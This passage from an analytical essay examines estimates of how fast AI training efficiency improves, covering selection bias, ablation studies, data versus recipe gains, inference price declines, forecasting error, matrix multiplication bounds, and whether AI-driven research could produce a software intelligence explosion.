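N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and t is the date in years. The rates g and h describe how quickly better methods increase the value of each parameter and token. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year. The fit to 231 language models gave g + h of about 1, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

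The 95% interval for the yearly gain was 1.8 to 6.3 times, close to the 2 to 6 times that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives, citing a 2024 study. A later recalculation with updated data widened the interval to 1.5 to 64 times. Continuing the estimated trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and they saw no gain as large as 10,000 times in their data.

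Their formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose how much data and compute to use partly according to how good their methods are. Suppose Anthropic has much better methods than xAI, can build the leading model with a modest dataset, and sees no reason to use more. If developers with better methods tend to use less data in this way, extra data would seem to help less than it does, and the fitted formula would attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

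There is some evidence of this selection effect. In controlled experiments, where the methods stay fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection caused the whole difference, the measured rate of improvement in data efficiency would be about nine times too high, so a doubling that seems to take one year would take about nine.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the developers with the most data have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, a true gain of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation.

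*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by measuring how much extra compute raises ability only among models trained with the same recipe. It measures ability on the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is fitted to results from 38 benchmarks. Within a family of models, ability rises by k units when the natural logarithm of compute rises by 1. Among leading models, ability at constant compute rises by b units a year. Matching that yearly improvement by adding compute alone would take e^(b/k) times as much compute. With average values of 0.297 for b and 0.168 for k, the efficiency gain is about 6 times a year.

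The result depends strongly on k, which they could measure in only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each.

| Family used to measure k | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The paper therefore gives a range of 1 to 50 times a year, which Epoch AI later listed as 2 to 50.

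Mertens and colleagues estimated the differences between developers directly. In their data on 809 models, shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective from around early 2023 to around late 2024. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within one company and period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The 60-fold and 41-fold differences are both larger than the shared gain, so a single yearly rate poorly describes what any particular developer achieves.

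Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, guessed in a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter that the training compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this one includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. He considers the evidence poor, but doubts that several methods would all indicate fast progress by coincidence. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the estimates come from records of models that developers chose to build, and Whitfill's objection applies to most of the estimates.

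Ho also sees a problem with his own figure of 10 times a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain so large a gain.

### What experiments can account for

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with known inventions. They first ran ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

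Most components made little difference. A newer way of representing token positions improved efficiency 1.44-fold, and the AdamW optimizer improved it 1.67-fold over an older optimizer. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network rescales its internal values. The common schedules for lowering the learning rate differed by less than 5%.

The team also compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, the main type of language model before transformers. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The separate savings multiply to a predicted 21.7-fold advantage for the transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. A likely reason is that modern components work better together, so an old part does more harm in a new design than in an old one.

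Some inventions were too hard to test at this scale. Published estimates of their efficiency gains are about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Including these gains brings the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law relating reducible loss to compute for each design. The exponent was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. With these exponents, when a transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's must grow about 24-fold to match the improvement, so the transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible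 loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. An early-style transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements barely changed the exponent.

The Chinchilla correction is the other gain that grows with scale, because the earlier advice on model size and data wasted more compute in larger runs. Extending all the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360 times. The shares in the table are based on logarithms because the gains multiply.

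| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other inventions included | 2.6 | 12% |

The two gains that grow with scale therefore make up 88% of the total. For someone training with only 10^16 operations, the gain over the decade might be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring.

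The main weakness is that the curves are extrapolated over five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs, which used roughly 10^17 operations. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total efficiency gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930-fold. LSTMs have also been tuned much less at large scale than transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap.

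The rough match between 3,360 and 22,000 therefore doesn't confirm either number. One depends on extending curves from tiny models, and the other on a yearly rate that may be biased. The small savings at small scale and the difference in slope are better supported, because the experiments measured both.

### A rate that depends on the baseline

Efficiency gains that grow with scale are a problem for any yearly rate. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that keep the same design while their compute grows about 4.1 times a year, in line with the historical trend.

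The efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, so a 1,000-fold gain in one year would become a 1,630-fold gain in the next. A dense transformer, in which every token passes through all the parameters, has the same slope as the mixture-of-experts model but needs twice the compute in every year. The gain over dense transformers therefore stays at twofold, a growth rate of 0%.

Both rates are correct, and the example involves no new invention. The 63% measures how much more compute it would take to keep using LSTMs as models grow. A developer with a fixed compute budget doesn't benefit from it.

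*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains how the usual way of calculating efficiency can mislead. Economists often write ability as A × T, where T is training compute and A is efficiency, and calculate A by dividing ability by compute. If existing methods already let ability grow as T², this calculation gives A = T, so ten times the compute appears to bring a tenfold efficiency gain even though the methods have not changed. The paper calls the evidence from Gundlach's team conclusive, which seems too strong given how small the team's models were.

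Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that this effect explains most of the yearly rate that Ho and colleagues found in 2024. A commenter on the post disagrees, because the data after 2018 cover models that vary in both date and compute. If newer models were no better than older ones with the same compute, a statistical fit should find no progress.

That is right in principle, but compute grew so steadily over time that its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the date. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents change over time, and these fitted almost as well as the one they chose. Their data can't show whether the gains came from a steady stream of inventions or from a few inventions that became more valuable with scale.

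### Better data or better recipes

Researchers often call the whole efficiency gain "algorithmic progress", although better training data can also reduce the compute needed. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that data account for most of the recent improvement. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this to a larger dataset that matches the abilities people test, with many artificial examples of mathematics, code and exam questions. He proposed training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, using the same compute, to find out whether the recipe or the data matters more.

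An experiment published in September 2026 did almost exactly that. The experimenters chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model, and the text collections ranged from web pages linked from Reddit to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered collection of web text. They trained models on combinations of these with between 10^17 and 10^19 operations, choosing the best model size for each amount of compute. Losses on different training texts aren't comparable, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

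At 10^19 operations, the newer data reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0 over six years, or 1.51 per year, and the newer recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 per year. Using both reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year. Multiplying the two separate factors would give 44, so the savings from data and recipes evidently overlap, as they did in the ablations.

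This is good evidence that data mattered more for small models on these tests, but the balance could differ for leading models. Some recipe changes mainly stabilize very large training runs or make long inputs practical, so they bring little benefit at 10^19 operations. Strict filtering may also help large models less, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, scored lower than those trained on the Reddit-based collection, perhaps because such material helps little with general multiple-choice questions. The experimenters also tuned few settings other than the learning rate, and they did not test artificial data or newly commissioned expert data, which companies now use heavily.

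The results do not contradict those of Gundlach's team, which tested no datasets and measured loss instead of benchmark scores. The team cites a study with 10^20 to 10^22 operations in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most about 3-fold. The study's own new dataset reportedly gained 10-fold.

### GPT-2 for $73

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, an open project for training small chatbots, combines several kinds of saving. With it, training a model that matches GPT-2 on a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests takes three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and costs about $73. OpenAI's GPT-2 training run in 2019 took a week on 32 of Google's chips and cost about $43,000. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

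Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Does it reduce training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | Yes |
| Better architecture, optimizer and settings | 5 | Yes |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | No |
| Software that uses the hardware better | 2.5 | No |

The hardware figure uses Epoch AI's estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, or about 6-fold in seven years. The other three figures are guesses that fit the total. If they are about right, only a factor of 40, or 1.7 times a year, is an efficiency gain in the sense of fewer operations, while cheaper hardware and better software reduce the price of each operation.

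This is close to the September experiment's 1.57 times a year, though the comparison is loose because the tests and compute budgets differ. The example also concerns an ability that was already seven years old, so it provides no evidence about how quickly the cost of more recent abilities falls.

### Amodei's four times a year

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that efficiency was probably improving about 4-fold a year. He said companies regularly find small improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold ones and occasionally 10-fold ones. Byrnes considers the 4-fold figure implausible. Seven years at that rate would multiply efficiency by about 16,000, but Byrnes thinks improvements to the learning algorithm itself since 2018 total 10-fold at most, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

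Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's training runs use 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. It buys more chips, communication between them slows the work, and the share drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company might count this as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, although the larger number of chips already appears in its compute growth. Published figures support part of this argument. One commenter lists large training runs since 2022 that used 38% to 55% of their chips' capacity, compared with 30% for a run on a single chip in 2019.

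Other commenters defended Amodei's estimate in different ways:

- Amodei was describing the current rate. He also cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68 times a year and said that progress had probably sped up. If the rate had risen steadily from 1.68 to 4 over seven years, the total would be about 800, not 16,000.
- The figure may include better data. Byrnes doubts this, because the passage mentions only changes to models and more efficient ways of running them.
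- The experiments by Gundlach's team leave out dozens of newer techniques, including many in DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Gundlach replied that the paper covers only the period up to mid-2023.

The point about timing is the strongest because it removes most of the apparent absurdity. Byrnes replied that progress should have been faster in the early years, when easy improvements were still available, but companies also have far more researchers now. Amodei's figure is not directly comparable with most of the others because it includes better use of hardware, which lowers the cost of training without reducing the number of operations.

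### The price of running a model

Falling prices for using AI models are separate from falling training costs. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They accounted for the number of tokens each model used as well as the price per token, because reasoning models can be cheap per token but write very long answers.

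Among models that offered the best value when they were released, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a competition mathematics test. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, was a factor of 4.7 a year, but its interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall.

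Part of the decline came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, the team looked at open-weight models, whose profit margins should be small because any company can host them. After adjustment for hardware prices, the price on GPQA-Diamond fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. This estimate covers only the best-value models, and the adjusted price did not clearly fall among all open-weight models.

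This running-cost figure is close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two as agreeing and gives the running-cost figure half the weight in a combined estimate. Byrnes thinks the two numbers measure different things, and attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which developers train small models on the outputs of large models that keep improving.

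Byrnes's distinction matters because developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it, which can lower the price for users. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters could reach the same loss with nearly three times as much training text. It would need about a third more compute to train but half as much to produce each token.

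These price declines also apply only to a fixed level of performance. According to *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the best models were larger and used more reasoning. If the price of computation falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the new record score costs 10 times as much as the old one did.

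## Whether efficiency gains can be assumed to continue

People who expect training to keep getting more efficient usually assume that the gains have been steady, that whatever produced them is still available, and that no limit is near. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and the historical evidence only partly supports the first two. The third is hard to test because no theorem gives a useful lower bound on the compute that a language model's abilities require.

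### How steady the gains have been

The familiar figure of 3 times a year is an average over about a decade of models, so the yearly gains may have varied. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that progress was uneven, with two changes producing most of the gain the experiments could account for. OpenAI's loss record is also uneven, with a long plateau before the fall of 2026.

The sources of progress have also shifted. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that over the preceding two or three years, the compute needed to reach a fixed pretraining loss fell each year by a factor of somewhat less than 3. The factor was not larger partly because companies had turned to reinforcement learning and better data. With those included, it puts the yearly gain on useful tasks at a factor of about 4.5. Both figures are rough guesses. Over the same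 period, the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by METR, grew surprisingly smoothly.

That smoothness is the best evidence for the first premise. Total progress can stay steady while its sources change if a new source appears before an old one fades. Reinforcement learning appeared in time, but one such replacement is weak evidence that there will be another.

### Ceilings by source

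Some sources of efficiency gains have calculable limits. Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that a training run can't use more than 100% of its chips' capacity. Large runs since 2022 have used 38% to 55%, so perfect use would make them 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast. Chips also calculate faster with shorter numbers, but a number needs at least one bit. If cost were proportional to length, going from 16 bits to one would reduce it by a factor of 16. Together, the two savings could reduce cost by a factor of 42 at most, equal to about 3.4 years of threefold annual gains. The real limit is probably much lower, since very short numbers make training less accurate. Both savings lower the price of training but not the number of operations.

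This kind of engineering never ends, because each new chip and each larger cluster creates new problems. Byrnes guesses that engineers might eventually make a hasty first version 20 times as fast, and that a further 3-fold speedup might still be possible after many months of work. But such savings can't keep compounding from 10-fold to 100-fold to 1,000-fold.

The supply of text limits how much developers can gain from filtering. Suppose they have 100 trillion tokens and keep the best tenth. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would train on those 10 trillion tokens once. If they kept only the best hundredth, it would have to train on the same trillion tokens ten times, and repeated text gradually loses its value. Redwood Research adds that once developers have found the good text, a model learns less from the rest than it used to, because less good text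 is left in it. Developers can pay experts to write more, but buying data each year is closer to buying chips than to discovering a better method.

Distillation can save far more. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. The 3% doesn't include training BERT, which had to exist first. Distillation reproduces the abilities of existing models with little compute, but it doesn't let a developer surpass the best existing model with the same compute. If the leading models stopped improving, the savings would run out as the small models caught up. Artificial problems in mathematics and code may be an exception, because a program can check the answers without a stronger model.

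The remaining source of gains is the learning method itself, and nobody knows how much further it can improve. The Chinchilla correction was a one-time gain because it fixed a mistake. Byrnes attributes efficiency gains of about 30% a year since 2018 to improvements in the method other than that correction and the transformer. Another change as important as the transformer could bring much more, but such changes have been too rare to forecast. If they arrive at random, one in the 14 years since AlexNet is compatible with an average rate of anything from one every two and a half years to one every 550 years.

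Byrnes connects this to an older disagreement. One side thinks machine learning researchers quickly get close to the best results their data and hardware allow, unless they switch to a different approach. The other expects a great many undiscovered improvements that together would improve efficiency by several orders of magnitude, but would take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the first view, though he doesn't consider it strong evidence. Even if he is right, the limit applies only to the current approach, and he expects a future kind of AI that needs very little compute to train.

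### If compute stops growing

Gains that grow with scale would stop if training runs stopped growing, so Gundlach and colleagues conclude that they require continued investment in compute.

Redwood Research expected in May 2025 that growth in compute would slow by around 2029, because of limits on investment or chip manufacturing. It estimated that AI chips already used about 15% of the relevant factory capacity, so AI chip production could double fewer than three times before manufacturers had to build new factories. Progress in AI would slow perhaps two or three years after growth in compute did.

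Some evidence also suggests that progress doesn't depend entirely on compute. Anson Ho writes in the Epoch AI newsletter that models' abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he attributes mainly to better data. If compute stopped growing, efficiency gains would therefore probably slow but not end, though how much they would slow is unknown.

### Sorting and matrix multiplication

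Sorting is a long-studied problem that shows how improvement can end. Bubble sort, a simple method that repeatedly compares neighbours, can need 499,500 comparisons to sort 1,000 items. Merge sort needs at most 8,977, about 56 times fewer, which is within about 5% of the proven minimum for methods that compare pairs. For n items, both merge sort's maximum and that minimum grow in proportion to n log n. Programmers can still make sorting faster on real machines, but no method that compares pairs can reduce the maximum number of comparisons for 1,000 items by another factor of 56.

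Matrix multiplication was long the standard example of a problem with an unknown limit. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the method taught in school takes n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and theorists have been lowering the exponent ever since. The last column of the table ignores constant factors, which can be enormous.

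| Year | Best known exponent | Multiplications for n = 10,000, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 170 |
| 1987 | 2.479 | 8.2 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 3.2 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 3.1 |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | 1.1 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 1.0 |

From 1990 to August 2026, every new record for the matrix multiplication exponent came from refining one technique, the laser method, and together these records lowered the exponent by less than 0.005. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) set the last of them, lowering the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system that improves programs, helped find the improvement, which saves about 0.15% of the multiplications for 10,000 × 10,000 matrices. Within weeks, OpenAI's proofs lowered the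 exponent by another 0.12.

*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) explains how OpenAI's technique improves on the laser method. The laser method starts from an efficient calculation that contains many small matrix products. Ideally these would combine into one large product, but they share a set of variables, and the same index counts rows in some products and columns in others. The laser method therefore discards products until the rest are independent, which wastes part of the calculation. OpenAI's technique instead aligns the indices so that the products can combine, and the extra computation this takes becomes negligible for large matrices. Li shows that applying the technique once to the calculation Strassen analysed in 1987 lowers the exponent from 2.479 to 2.322. This is lower than any record up to August 2026, so the technique reduced the exponent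 more than all the refinements since 1987 combined.

Theorists had proved limits, but only for particular techniques. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall showed in 2015 that a broad version of the laser method, applied to the usual starting calculation, couldn't bring the exponent below 2.3078. Their proof was correct, but it didn't cover OpenAI's technique. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam then proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) that the ingredients of OpenAI's method couldn't bring it below 2.25.

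This time the limit applied to every method that uses only arithmetic. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof as an argument by contradiction. If a faster method existed, certain networks that test whether all the items in a list are different could be made smaller than the minimum size OpenAI had proved they need. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checked proof and confirmed it with two separate checking programs.

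The true exponent lies between 2 and 2.37, and neither the trend nor expert opinion had been a good guide to it. The trend had been nearly flat at 2.37, which could easily have looked like a floor. Many theorists expected the exponent to be 2, and Aaronson recalls colleagues expressing extreme confidence in that.

Although training a network consists mostly of matrix multiplication, the result has little direct effect on deep learning. Maier notes that it won't change practical computing, and the new lower bound applies to exact products of arbitrary matrices. A better model or dataset can reduce the number of multiplications needed to reach a given loss, however much computation each one takes.

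### 113 families of algorithms

Sorting and matrix multiplication are only two cases. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses data from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. It groups algorithms into 113 families, one for each problem, and counts a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case running time grows more slowly with input size.

About half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a polynomial-time algorithm replaced an exponential-time one. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Sherry and Thompson contrast these large but infrequent steps with the smooth progress of computer hardware.

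The size of the problem made a large difference:

| Size of input | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

The total improvement in finding a point's nearest neighbour was 15-fold in a dataset of 100 points and about 4 million-fold in one of 100 million. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with scale.

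Improvements have also become less common. In the 1970s, 34% of the algorithm families known by then improved, and the share was lower in later decades. Sherry and Thompson can't tell whether this happened because some algorithms had reached their theoretical limits, because the easy discoveries had already been made, or because researchers had moved to approximate methods.

That last possibility matters for deep learning, which is approximate. The study covers only exact problems with guaranteed solutions, while developers train a model to do well on typical text and can use any pattern in it. Deep learning therefore probably has more room for improvement than an exact problem does, and no lower bound like the one for sorting limits it. It is closer to matrix multiplication before October 2026, with a few large ideas, long periods of refinement and an unknown limit. In that position, the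 pace of progress isn't evidence of how close the limit is.

### Trends in other technologies

A trend can be useful for forecasting without a proof, and many technologies have improved at fairly regular rates. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws on the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, transistors and beer. For each year in the record, they fitted the laws to earlier data and compared the forecasts with later costs. Wright's law, under which cost falls as a power of cumulative production, gave the best forecasts. Moore's law, under which cost falls at a constant rate over time, was almost as good.

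The two laws give similarly accurate forecasts because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a cost that falls 20% with each doubling also falls 20% every three years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when one law's forecast is wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction by a similar amount.

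Moore's law and Wright's law would make different predictions if production stopped growing. Suppose efficiency has tripled every year while training compute has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, and yearly compute then stays constant. Moore's law predicts that efficiency will improve by a further factor of 243 in five years. Wright's law, with cumulative compute in place of cumulative production, predicts a factor of only 3.4. We can't tell from past data which law applies to deep learning as long as compute keeps growing steadily.

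### A five-year forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts tend to be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average plus a random shock. The shocks don't cancel out later, so a bad year leaves the technology permanently behind its old trend. If the shocks have a standard deviation of K, and a forecaster estimates the average change from m yearly changes, the typical error after τ years is

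K × √(τ + τ²/m).

The term τ comes from the τ new shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The term τ²/m comes from past shocks, which distort the estimated average and so add the same error for every year of the forecast.

The same formula works for efficiency, which is the inverse of the compute needed for a given result. If efficiency has tripled every year, the five-year forecast is a gain of 3^5, or 243 times. With 11 yearly changes and an illustrative K of 0.5, the typical error is 0.5 × √(5 + 25/11), or about 1.35 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of about 3.9. The range within one standard deviation of the forecast is therefore 63 to 940 times.

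Several adjustments make the range wider:

| Assumption | Factor at one standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula, K = 0.5 | 3.9 | 63 to 940 |
| With K estimated from the same 11 changes | 4.5 | 54 to 1,100 |
| With shocks that partly carry over to the next year | 5.8 | 42 to 1,400 |
| Basic formula, K = 0.85 | 10 | 24 to 2,400 |

Farmer and Lafond found clear evidence that shocks carry over, and the third row uses the degree of carryover that best matched their data. They also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable, which the last row reflects. Their straight-line fit implies a K of about 0.85 for a technology that improves threefold a year, although a different fit to the same data gives 0.54. Both values are extrapolations, because the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved only about 2.3-fold a year.

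Farmer and Lafond's forecasting record may also be too favourable. They began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them crude oil and nuclear electricity. They judged this from each technology's full cost history, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Even for the remaining 53, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years.

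A larger problem for deep learning is that nobody has 11 reliable yearly measurements of efficiency. Farmer and Lafond used observed prices, whereas deep learning researchers have to infer efficiency from models that differ in many ways. Ho's 80% interval for the current rate is 2 to 50 times a year. If the rate stayed constant, the gain over five years would be anywhere from 32 times to 312 million times, so uncertainty about the current rate matters far more than the random shocks. The technology record makes it reasonable to expect further gains, but not to rely on a particular amount.

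### Research effort and AI researchers

Efficiency gains come from research, so forecasting them also requires considering how much research will be done. Economists describe the relationship between research and efficiency with a number, r, called the returns to research. When cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^r. If r is 1, efficiency doubles, and if r is 2, it quadruples.

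With r = 1, efficiency can triple every year only if cumulative research also triples every year. After five years, the total would have to be 243 times what it is today. Companies can't hire people at that pace for long, so at this value of r the trend would slow unless something other than people did the research.

AI systems have begun to do some AI research and development. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's work in this area in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures who led the work, not how much efficiency improved. If people did the other 74% at their usual speed, the same work would get done at most 1.35 times as fast, even if the AI-led part took no time. The increase over six months is more striking than the level, because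 a share that kept growing that quickly would soon include most of the work.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a more specific skill, choosing experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

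### When returns to research exceed 1

If AI systems did all the research, their efficiency would affect the speed of further research, because a company could run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to efficiency. The value r = 1 is then a threshold:

- If r is 1, each doubling of cumulative research takes as long as the one before, because the work doubles and so does the speed.
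- If r is 2, the speed quadruples while the work doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.
- If r is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last, and progress gradually slows.

If each doubling of efficiency took half as long as the one before, and the first took a year, all the later ones together would take only one more year. This could not continue forever, because every ability must require some minimum amount of compute. The calculation shows only that progress would accelerate until something limited it. Writers call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

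Ho says published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Many assume that efficiency has improved 3-fold a year. If the true rate is 10-fold, as Ho guesses, the same research has produced larger gains, so r must be higher. Ho expects the estimates to rise several-fold, but by the definition of r they would rise by a factor of log 10/log 3, or about 2.1.

The objection from compute bottlenecks, by contrast, implies that estimates of r are too high, because they credit research with some gains that came from using old inventions at larger scale. If efficiency improved 3-fold a year, and growth in compute alone accounted for a factor of 1.63 (the growth that Gundlach and colleagues calculated for transformers relative to LSTMs), then research produced only the remaining factor of 1.84. An estimated r of 1.5 would fall to about 0.83, which implies that progress would slow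 down rather than explode.

Research also needs compute for experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Ho adds that training for reasoning would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. If the speed of research grew as the square root of both the number of researchers and the compute for experiments, then 100 times as many AI researchers with the same chips would speed up research only 10 times, and the threshold for r would rise from 1 to 2.

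AI researchers might get past these limits by finding methods that work much better at the same training compute, or by building better data and training tasks, for which the bottleneck may be weaker. The *TasteVal* result matters because getting more from each experiment is like having more chips. However, it covers only eight tasks and doesn't establish whether a model can predict which ideas will still work in the largest training runs.

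Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample, because specialists missed a powerful idea for almost four decades before an AI system found it. But a computer can check a proof with little compute, while a new training method may need a large run to show that it works. Ho therefore leans towards thinking that the need for compute will prevent an explosion. He still gives about a 15% chance to a gain of five orders of magnitude in one year, which would take five years at his estimate of the current pace.

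## What open reasoning models showed about the cost of training

Leading developers rarely publish what their training runs cost, but DeepSeek has done so twice. In December 2024 it put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.6 million, and in September 2025 it put the cost of turning V3's base model into the reasoning model R1 at $294,000. Both figures are credible, but they cover only the final training runs. People have cited R1 as evidence that costs suddenly fell below their trend, that reasoning takes very little data, and that small teams no longer need scale.

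### A sparse base model

R1 started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters. In most of its layers, a router scores 256 experts for each token and activates the best 8, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes. A shared expert also processes every token. Each token therefore uses 37 billion parameters, about one in 18.

A router can send too much of the work to a few experts, which leaves the chips holding the others idle. Earlier designs discouraged this by adding a penalty to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes adding an adjustable number to each expert's score instead. After every training step, the software lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. DeepSeek also used 8-bit numbers in much of the calculation and arranged the work so that chips could exchange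 data while calculating.

The model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, training would have taken 18 times as many operations. That model would probably have been better, though, so the factor of 18 overstates the efficiency gain.

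A fairer comparison comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi. Two of the models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The dense model uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token, while the sparse model uses 4.7 billion of its 36 billion. The sparse model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark, with about a seventh of the computation per token. It also had a new form of attention, so sparsity may not explain the whole saving.

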